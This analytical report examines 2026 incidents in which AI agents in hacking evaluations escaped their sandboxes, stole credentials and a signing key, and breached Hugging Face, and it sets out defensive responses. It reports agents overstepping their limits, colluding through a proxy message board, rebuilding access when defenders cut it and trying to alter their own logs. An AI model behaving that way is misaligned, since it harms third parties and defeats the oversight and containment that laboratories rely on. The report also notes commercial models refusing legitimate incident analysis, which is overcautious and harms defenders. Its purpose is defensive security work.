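Anthropic had already spent the spring tightening its own infrastructure. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For these, it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

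After the July review, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and is using unreleased models to look for weaknesses in its virtual machines. It also added live monitoring that can end a task. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, which it had never tested before the incidents.

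Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including the instructions and probing described above. By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the model's API keys are kept outside it. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. External evaluations have resumed on these terms. How well partners follow them is not public, and the assurance provided by a commitment to verify depends on what evidence the laboratory asks to see.

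Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and notified the affected parties. It is expanding its manual review of what models do, and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up with its customers, which addresses the misunderstanding. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* says the company gave few details of how it had fixed the fault. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such evaluations securely. Until a partner can show how it keeps an environment closed, a laboratory has good reason to insist on running its own connection test before each evaluation.

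## Detecting trouble and stopping a run

If an agent finds a way out that the isolation tests didn't cover, the laboratory has to notice and stop the agent. About seven weeks before OpenAI shut down the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, it had evidence that its agents were getting past their restrictions.

### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI has published most of the sequence. The last column gives the response that a stricter rule would have required.

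| Date (2026) | What staff knew | What they decided | What a stricter rule would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no decision to stop or escalate | Tell the security team the same day, and pause the runs until someone closes the route |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package proxy as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop | Stop the evaluation and inspect the proxy for other changes |
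| 4–5 July | The proxy had failed, and responders found an unauthorised user and plugins that could run commands. Someone had gained administrator control | Take the proxy offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild | Also read the agents' transcripts to find out what they had been doing |
| 7 July | Engineers had closed the known route to administrator rights | Resume cybersecurity evaluations | Get approval from someone outside the evaluation team, who has seen the earlier reports |
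| 19 July | The monitoring tool had detected unusual identity requests from roles belonging to the proxy | Investigate, then begin stopping evaluations | Pause every run that could use the proxy, then investigate |

The best chance to stop the run was probably on 27 June. Agents had become administrators of the proxy the evening before, but the first confirmed case of their running code through its plugins was on 29 June. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A port sweep, which tries many machines to see which accept connections, is normal in a hacking test, so staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the evaluation was working as intended. A better rule would depend on the target of the action. An agent would be allowed to sweep the simulated network it has to attack, but a sweep of the laboratory's own research environment would stop the run.

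The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, as did the team that had seen it in May. Yet OpenAI says the leaders of the 5 July response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the compromise as a server fault and had a rebuilt proxy online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. If staff could have searched a single list of incidents by service, they might have found two earlier reports about the same proxy.

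On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of a node and created privileged pods. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come before all three.

The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a weekend, as did the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer on call on a Sunday may hesitate to stop an expensive run without a manager's approval. A written rule should therefore let that engineer stop the run alone and state that nobody will blame them if the alarm is false.

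OpenAI has been inconsistent about how far it was at fault. Its technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary for a general audience, a blog post published the same day, says they should have. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. For 27 June, "failed to act" is more accurate than "missed", since the alert worked and responders traced it to the right evaluation.

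### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the real threats from the noise in its security alerts. This system detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. Such a system is useful against attacks by agents, because the individual steps can look unimportant. SANS, a security training organisation, says each probe in the early reconnaissance was too weak to trigger an escalation.

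The system was still slow to get people involved. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut their network access and almost 58 hours after a worker first exposed its credentials. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the signals were never connected during the attack, but Hugging Face says that connecting them revealed it. According to Delinea, the system connected the signals but did not rate them as urgent, which may explain the difference. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

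OpenAI had an advantage over Hugging Face because it held the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and wondered why frontier laboratories didn't do it. OpenAI did so for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not turned those monitors on for the evaluations in this incident, which ran with fewer safeguards than its products. A laboratory should check monitoring coverage run by run, starting with the runs that have the fewest other safeguards.

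#### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. It recovered records of about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July, or more than five a minute that day. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so investigators had to find the damaging ones among thousands of failures. Some of the records came from a third party's sandbox that the agents had used as a base. The company, quoted by Schneier, said its staff retrieved logs from the sandbox while stopping the intrusion and matched them with records from its own platform.

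Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safeguards rejected the material because it contained real attack commands. The models that refused included Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

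The agents had scrambled the data they took, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out how to unscramble the data. If they had stopped at the plain search, they could have left three-quarters of the stolen credentials off the list to revoke.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders trusted access to its models. This should help, but SANS argues that an "exception process is not a fallback" and that defenders should have a tested model to fall back on. A provider could take days to approve access, or its service could be down. AI laboratories can use their own models with the safeguards off, but they should choose one that did not take part in the incident and test it on old logs before they need it.

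### Which records a research cluster needs

A responder has to find out quickly which run is responsible, what it has reached, and which credentials it may have taken, but no single record contains all of this.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control-plane audit log | Which account read a Secret, requested a token or created a pod | Requests sent directly to a kubelet, and what a program does inside its pod |
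| Cloud identity log | Which cloud role made a request, and from which address | Which run was responsible, if several share the role |
| Network flows | Which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much | What the traffic contained, and where a relay sent it next |
| Host sensors | Which programs started on a node, gained privileges or opened sensitive files | Whatever happens after someone with root access turns the sensor off |
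| Agent transcripts | The agent's commands, their results and its stated reasoning | What programs do after the agent has started them |

Elastic recommends pairing host records with control-plane and cloud logs. A host sensor can show a program collecting a credential, and the other logs can show someone using it, possibly from a different machine. The two events together rarely have an innocent explanation, though either one alone might.

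Elastic also recommends alerting on outcomes instead of trusting everything an approved agent does. This is especially useful on a research cluster, where agents start command lines and install packages so often that an alert for each would be useless. A sandbox should never read a Secret, use a credential from another run or connect to an outside address, so any of these can justify paging someone. Other signs are better as supporting evidence. Hugging Face's responders noticed agents repeating actions that had already succeeded and mentioning benchmark tasks in their searches, which helped to show that the intruder was an AI system and what it was trying to do.

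#### Joining the records

These records are more useful if they all carry the same run identifier. The scheduler can create one when a run starts and attach it to the run's pods, service account, cloud role sessions and transcripts. Network flow records identify pods only by address, so the platform also has to record which pod had which address and when. A responder can then search for one run and see all of its recorded activity.

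A run's identifier is easily lost at a relay. When a package proxy fetches something for an agent, the next system receives the proxy's address and credentials instead of the agent's. The alert on 19 July had this problem. It concerned the proxy's roles, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym only later. A relay should therefore log which run made each request. Until it does, responders who see suspicious traffic from the relay have to pause every run that can use that relay.

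The search should extend beyond the run that set off the alert. The newsletter tl;dr sec advises following an alert to every related identity, credential, session and policy. In July, this would have led from one agent to hundreds of others, because the agents shared credentials on the message board.

#### Keeping the records out of reach

An agent that can edit its own records can hide what it did or make a grader accept a cheat. METR found that agents tried this in July. The collectors should send records straight to storage in a separate cloud account, under an identity that can add entries but not change or delete them. No workload should have access to that storage.

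This protects entries that have already arrived, but an agent with root access to a node can stop the sensor there or feed it false data. The monitoring system should therefore raise an alarm when a sensor stops reporting. OpenAI's agents read sensor credentials on 19 July. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but the credentials might have let them interfere with the system that had just raised the alarm.

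Teams may want to delete logs early to save on storage. Agents wrote their first known file to OpenAI's proxy on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. If OpenAI had kept records for only 90 days, the earliest evidence would have started to disappear as the investigation began. Anthropic found an intrusion seven months after it happened by searching old transcripts. Keeping identity, control-plane and network records for a year seems a reasonable minimum, and transcripts of hacking evaluations are worth keeping at least as long.

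### Decoy credentials as alarms

A decoy credential looks like a real password or token but gives access to nothing. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign that someone is looking for credentials, and a much clearer one than a port sweep or a strange download. SANS recommends using decoys liberally, including fake package servers and whole fake clusters, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones.

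The July agents would probably have set off such alarms, because they routinely tested the credentials they found. A decoy in the secret store they read on 19 July could have raised an alert at once, even if no agent had tried to use it. OpenAI says it is now adding tripwires based on deception.

An operator puts a different decoy credential in each place an agent might search, such as a secret store, a shared cache or a node's files. The alert then shows where the credential came from, but it does not prove which run used it, because an agent may have copied it from a message board. The service that receives the decoy has to recognise it and report the attempt to a system outside the cluster. Backup programs and security scanners read everything in a store, so the operator needs to exclude them by name or they will cause false alarms.

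Decoys need more care in training than in evaluation. If an agent finds one and gets no reward for using it, training might teach the model to avoid credentials in general, which would be welcome, or only to recognise decoys. Nobody has published evidence on which is more likely. Laboratories should therefore change the decoys in training clusters often, and should not treat unused decoys as proof that no agent is searching for credentials.

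tl;dr sec describes "context bombs" from the company Tracebit, which are decoy secrets whose text is also meant to stop an AI attacker. These may work for a company defending itself against strangers, but an ordinary decoy is safer on a research cluster because it doesn't disturb the evidence of the agent's behaviour.

### When an alert should stop a run

OpenAI's most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

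The new rule requires an evaluation to pause after an alert unless someone shows that the alert is wrong. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule would have required a pause, since the responders' findings confirmed that the alert was right. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

Agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. In July, Hugging Face's credentials reached the agents' message board in less time than that. OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of its monitor identifying a problem, so almost an hour could pass before the pause. For a few unmistakable events, such as a sandbox reaching the internet or using a decoy, the system should pause the run automatically and let people decide whether to resume it.

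False alarms limit how useful monitoring can be. Suppose a run has 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff get three false pages, which is manageable. At one in 1,000 they get 30 pages, and if each takes half an hour to rule out, that is 15 hours of work. Staff under that pressure start dismissing alerts without reading them. Pausing only the agent that triggered an alert disrupts less work than stopping the whole run, but it may not be enough if other agents can reach the same service.

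#### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which covers models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first exposed worker on 11 July, the alert would have come at least five hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials. Pausing the run then could have prevented the whole intrusion.

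The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it comes from a test on the same incident that OpenAI had investigated to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect something new. Even by OpenAI's account, the agents might already have been on the internet for two days before the page. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's July monitoring of its internal agents.

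OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. That addresses the lack of coverage in July, but it would not have changed the decision to continue on 27 June, which people made after a different tool raised the alarm.

### Stopping a run, in order

A team that suspects an intrusion by its own agents should take five steps.

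1. Halt the run. The laboratory stops answering the agents' requests to the model and blocks the scheduler from launching more copies. It should freeze the pods instead of deleting them, because deletion destroys evidence and Kubernetes may simply create replacements.
2. Cut the network. Programs that an agent started can keep working without the model. At Hugging Face, agents had left a script on the workers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Responders should block traffic from outside the node, where an agent with root access cannot undo it.
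3. Preserve the evidence. They copy the disks, memory, caches and logs to storage that workloads cannot reach. The copies will contain working credentials, so few people should have access to them.
4. Revoke the credentials. The list should include everything the agents could have read, whether or not a log shows them using it. Signing keys come first, because anyone who holds one can replace the tokens that responders cancel.
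5. Rebuild. Engineers reinstall the affected systems from clean images and do not restore old caches or accounts. Someone who was not responsible for the run should approve the restart.

The order of the steps matters most at the start. If responders cancel a password while the agents are still running, the agents will get an error and look for another way in. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents in that breach rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. The later steps can overlap. Copying a large disk can take hours, and leaving a stolen administrator password working until the copy is complete would be reckless, so responders can start the copy and begin revoking credentials while it runs.

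Preserving evidence before deleting files can also identify other victims. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had saved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. When it contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI then realized that both companies might be investigating the same incident.

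Halting everything is difficult when agents in different evaluations work together, as they did in this case. OpenAI is building a tool to stop workloads across the company by agent type or task. A laboratory without such a tool should at least know which runs use each shared service and who can stop them.

### The signing key left in the cache

On 13 July agents broke into the rebuilt package proxy and stole the key it used to sign login tokens. On 19 July agents in a separate evaluation found signing material left over from the attack, along with code for making tokens, in the proxy's readable cache. They used both to become administrators again.

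The later agents did not need to find the original flaw or keep a program hidden on the server. Deleting administrator accounts would have given little protection while the key still worked. Replacing the key would have made the leftover copies useless, even if responders never found them.

The leftover key shows why a shared service needs cleaning between runs even when nobody suspects an intrusion. OpenAI apparently had not detected the theft before 19 July, so the key was not a failure of its clean-up on 5 and 6 July. A laboratory can avoid most leftovers by giving each run its own storage, copying the records it needs when the run ends, and then deleting the storage.

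Models can also stay in use because someone overlooked them. OpenAI reported shutting down all workloads that used the internal research model's family by 23 July, but later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped training models derived from the model behind most of the attack. An inventory for responders should therefore cover saved copies of a model and anything trained from them, as well as machines and credentials.

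### How much the companies had to clean up

OpenAI removed the agents' six pods and 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 proxy repositories. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, a database and storage systems, and blocked all runs of ExploitGym.

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across its systems. Staff struggled to tell this code from a real rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about. They also checked the company's published container images and packages and found that they matched the expected versions.

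Better records could have reduced the rebuilding, though probably not by much. A log of which agent wrote each file would help staff recognise harmless exercise code. But once an intruder has had root access to a node, its own records are no longer reliable, and reinstalling it is usually quicker than proving it clean.

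## Judging whether a cluster is fit for a given model

Nearly every research cluster has some known faults, so a reviewer has to decide which ones are acceptable for a particular run. That depends on the model as well as the cluster, because a barrier that contains a model with little hacking skill may fail against one that can write its own exploits.

### Six findings in an imaginary cluster

Suppose a laboratory's cluster runs about 1,000 workloads on a normal day, 700 of them sandboxes for agents. The laboratory has a new model that can find previously unknown software flaws. The laboratory wants to test the model's hacking ability with safeguards off, and later to train it on ordinary tasks. Three engineers are free to make repairs. The numbers are imaginary, but the cluster's faults resemble ones that real companies have had or that Kubernetes has by default.

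| Finding | What it exposes | Workloads affected | Fix | Engineer-days | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes hold a token for an account that can read Secrets in every namespace | Every team's passwords and keys | 700 | Remove the token, and give each run's worker its own narrow account | 4 | A few jobs fail in the first week |
| Pods can reach the metadata service | The nodes' cloud credentials | 1,000 | Give the jobs that need the cloud their own identity, then block the service | 8 | A job that the team overlooks fails when it next saves |
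| The package proxy can contact any internet address | The internet, indirectly | 800 | Replace it with a package snapshot that has no outbound route | 15 | Packages are up to a week old |
| Agents' code runs in ordinary containers on shared nodes | The node and its other pods | 700 | Use small virtual machines on separate nodes | 20 | Tasks that handle many files run more slowly |
| Monitoring leaves out evaluations, and nothing pauses a run automatically | Nothing directly, but an intrusion lasts longer | 200 | Extend the monitoring and connect it to an automatic pause | 6 | False alarms interrupt some agents |
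| Secrets are unencrypted in the control plane's database | Secrets in a stolen disk or backup | 1,000 | Turn on encryption and rewrite the existing Secrets | 2 | None that researchers would notice |

Ranking the fixes by workloads affected per engineer-day gives a bad order. It puts encryption first by a wide margin, at 500, and monitoring last, at 33. But encryption matters only if someone gets access to the database's storage, which a sandbox should have no way to reach.

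It is better to count what still stands between an agent and the thing exposed. Nothing protects the Secrets from the sandboxes' account, or the cloud credentials from the pods. The proxy and the shared kernel are each a single barrier made of software. Monitoring doesn't fit this count, but it deserves a high place because it is the only one of the six fixes that also helps with faults the review missed. The order is then:

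1. The sandboxes' token and account (4 days)
2. The metadata service (8 days)
3. Monitoring and the automatic pause (6 days)
4. The package proxy (15 days)
5. Virtual machines for agents' code (20 days)
6. Encryption of stored Secrets (2 days)

Everything except encryption must be in place before any run with the new model, which will take 53 engineer-days, or about 18 working days for three people. The proxy and the containers are safe only if their software has no flaw that the model can find, and this model is good at finding such flaws. The laboratory should therefore not postpone work on them, though it will be tempted to because that work takes the most time. Encryption should follow soon, since it takes only two days.

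The laboratory can start its hacking evaluation sooner by building a small separate cluster for it. The tasks are known in advance, so the sandboxes can use prebuilt images and need no package proxy. If the new cluster takes 15 engineer-days and the monitoring takes six, the three engineers finish both in seven working days.

| Proposed run | Decision |
|---|---|
| An older model with little hacking skill, on ordinary tasks | Start no new runs until the team has fixed the account, metadata service and monitoring |
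| The new model, in a hacking evaluation | Use only the separate cluster, with monitoring on and no credentials in common with the main one |
| The new model, in training on ordinary tasks | Wait for everything except encryption |

A fix counts as finished when a test confirms it, such as an isolation test run from a pod like the agent's own. The reviewer should also make findings hard to dismiss. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' flags on training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Requiring a written reason and a second person's agreement for each dismissal would make such mistakes less likely.

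### Why a second layer may add little

Several of these fixes add a new barrier behind an existing one. The new barrier helps less if a single event could defeat both.

Suppose there are two layers and each fails in 1 percent of runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same run is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

Now add a shared cause, such as a mistake in a template that configures both layers, which disables them together in 0.5 percent of runs. In the remaining 99.5 percent they fail independently, as before:

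0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.5 percent

Complete failure is now about 50 times as likely. Over 1,000 runs, the laboratory should expect about five complete failures, whereas with independent layers it would probably see none. The usual ways of strengthening a defence barely reduce this risk.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 0.01% |
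| Two layers with a shared cause at 0.5% | 0.51% |
| The same, plus a third layer that the shared cause also disables | 0.50% |
| The same two layers, each ten times more reliable | 0.50% |
| The same two layers, with the shared cause cut to 0.25% | 0.26% |

OpenAI drew the same lesson from the July incident. It says every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. It also recommends extra controls against attacks on the control environment (the systems that apply and enforce the rules), which is often the shared cause when several controls fail together.

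To find shared causes of failure, a reviewer can check each pair of layers for a single credential, machine, person or supplier that could disable both. For example, the node usually enforces both the sandbox and the network policy, so compromising the node could disable both.

This arithmetic is more accurate for accidents than for agents because an agent, unlike a forgotten setting, can keep working on the next layer after it has passed one. OpenAI's statement that agents have to get past all independent controls simultaneously holds only if somebody notices when the first one fails and repairs it. Otherwise agents can take the layers one at a time, and 1 percent will be far too low an estimate of the second layer's failure rate.

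### Benchmarks, standards and frameworks

Several published yardsticks can help a reviewer, though their writers mostly had other intruders in mind.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, recommends settings in its CIS Kubernetes Benchmark. Version 2.0.1, which CIS (2026) announced in June, covers Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Application Container Security Guide* in 2017. RAND, a research organisation, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. Laboratories' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, tie safeguards to what a model can do. The narrowest standard is the set of practices Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to follow.

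| Yardstick | What it covers | Does it treat the workload as a possible intruder? | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Kubernetes Benchmark | Settings of the control plane, nodes and policies | Partly, by limiting what pods may do | Supporting services such as a package proxy |
| NIST's container guide | Images, the registries that store them, containers, host systems and software such as Kubernetes | Yes, where an attacker has taken over a container | How well the advice works against agents, since it predates them |
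| RAND's security levels | Theft of model weights | Mostly no, since the levels describe human attackers | Small leaks, and attacks on other organisations |
| Laboratories' frameworks | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for | To a growing extent | Whether the safeguards work as described |
| Anthropic's practices for evaluators | Sandboxes, network access, prompts and monitoring | Yes | Permissions inside the cluster |

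#### The CIS benchmark

The CIS benchmark is the easiest to apply because software can check many of its recommendations. KubeDojo's *Module 6.2*, a training course, lists five areas: control plane components, the etcd database, control plane configuration, worker nodes and policies. Level 1 recommendations should cause little disruption, while Level 2 adds protection that may stop some software from working. The benchmark also covers RBAC and pod security, according to Wazuh, whose open-source security platform can check a cluster's settings against it. Level 2 is the better starting point for a cluster that runs agents, and the team can record an exception wherever a recommendation breaks something.

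In the imaginary cluster, the benchmark should reveal the unencrypted Secrets and prompt someone to check the account the sandboxes use. But no Kubernetes setting shows where the package proxy can connect, or whether anyone monitors the agents' transcripts. The laboratory could fix every problem the scan finds and still have several urgent faults.

The score can be misleading. KubeDojo explains that some checks count towards a compliance percentage, so a cluster that fails one check in 100 may score 99 percent even if that check concerns access to every Secret. On a managed service, a scan normally cannot inspect the provider's control plane, according to GoLinuxCloud's *Audit Kubernetes Against the CIS Benchmark with kube-bench*. CIS's separate benchmarks for Amazon's and Microsoft's managed services fit those clusters better. The reviewer should also match the benchmark edition to the cluster's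 Kubernetes version, since there are now versions newer than 1.35.

#### NIST and RAND

NIST's guide is more useful for designing a cluster than for scoring one. It warns that containers are a weaker boundary than virtual machines and advises keeping containers of different sensitivity on different hosts. Both points support the most expensive fix in the imaginary cluster, and both were good advice years before agents could escape a container.

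RAND's security levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority efforts by the most capable states. They matter for a research cluster because an agent that copied its own weights would be very hard to recall. But a laboratory could protect its weights well and still let an agent break into another company. One common protection, which Anthropic announced in 2025, limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, but sending a password would take a fraction of a second.

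#### Laboratories' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), published under its scaling policy, considers harm that begins inside the company with a misaligned model. It lists sandboxing in training and evaluations among the measures that can block such harm, alongside weight security and review of code changes. This makes it much more relevant to a cluster reviewer than a framework that covers only theft.

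A framework can only describe safeguards, though, and one of them may have stopped working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifier coverage for chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for eleven months. A cluster's network rules can also fail without anyone noticing, although this gap did not involve clusters.

More broadly, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra is writing about loss of control in general, where no settled methods exist. Claims about cluster settings are easier to check. A laboratory could state which destinations its sandboxes can reach, and an outsider with access could test that claim in a day or so.

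Anthropic's practices for evaluators come closest to what a reviewer needs, but they barely cover service accounts or what else runs on the node, so they work best alongside the CIS benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute is right that an environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, but that principle doesn't include anything specific for a reviewer to check.

### What METR made of Anthropic's low risk rating

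In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

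METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not inspect any clusters. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' doubts also fit Anthropic's own claim, which is only that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

If a cluster's rating depends on the model's limited capabilities, it stops being valid as models improve. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of serious harm is the chance that a model can cause it, times the chance that it tries, times the chance that the barriers fail. If the chance that the model can cause harm rises from 5 percent to 50 percent and it is still as likely to try, the chance that the barriers fail has to drop to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

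Capabilities are rising fast enough for this to matter within a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Longer time horizons are a security concern even though they don't measure hacking skill, because the July agents were more likely to leave their sandboxes the longer they could work.

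A laboratory may not notice when a model crosses an important capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Kinniment and colleagues add that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If a reviewer can't tell whether a new model is good at finding flaws, it is safer to assume that it is.

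Approval for a cluster should name the model it covers and expire when a more capable model is brought onto the cluster. Yearly audits alone are too infrequent, since a cluster that passed in January could be running far more capable models by December. Even if the model stays the same, a three-month limit on approval would be reasonable because the cluster will have changed.

Some fixes also stay effective longer than others. Once the team removes a password from a sandbox, even a stronger model can't find it there. A proxy or a kernel protects less as models get better at finding flaws in it, even if its settings stay the same. As models improve, engineers should put more effort into removing credentials and connections and less into guarding them.

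### What the fixes cost in research

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their research to make these repairs. After its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI set conditions on the network, prompts, monitoring and review for any workload it restarted. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking evaluations to resume.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. In the spring, Anthropic had already prioritized security work over research where necessary. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by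 early summer.

Neither company's account includes an estimate of how much research it lost, or of how much work the same repairs would have taken if engineers had made them earlier. A rough estimate is possible for the imaginary cluster, where all six fixes take 55 engineer-days. An incident that stopped 40 researchers for two working weeks would lose 400 researcher-days, so the fixes would, on average, save as much time as they take if they cut the chance of such a pause by about 14 percentage points.

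That calculation leaves out the delays that remain after the fixes. If slower sandboxes and requests for missing packages take an hour a week from each of the 40 researchers, the laboratory loses about 250 working days a year. To save as much research time as they use, the fixes then have to cut the chance of a pause by about 76 percentage points in the first year, which makes them much harder to justify on research time alone. The calculation also leaves out the cost of idle machines and the harm to other companies, which the laboratory has no right to trade against its own convenience. Even so, the comparison suggests that engineers should work at least as hard on reducing the daily delays as on the original repair. Adding a missing package within the hour would help more than finishing the snapshot server a few days sooner.

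Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. The first claim is plausible, because several ordinary precautions were missing in July. The second is harder to judge, because developers need both and the July models' alignment was plainly poor. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, partly to slow those that move too fast.

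Competition makes slowing down harder, because a laboratory that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue. Anthropic separates one company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed from coordination across the industry, which it says needs governments and should be verifiable. A reviewer can't wait for that coordination, but Anthropic's exit criteria are a useful example to follow. A laboratory that writes down the conditions for ending a pause before the pause begins is less likely to restart simply because a rival has released something.
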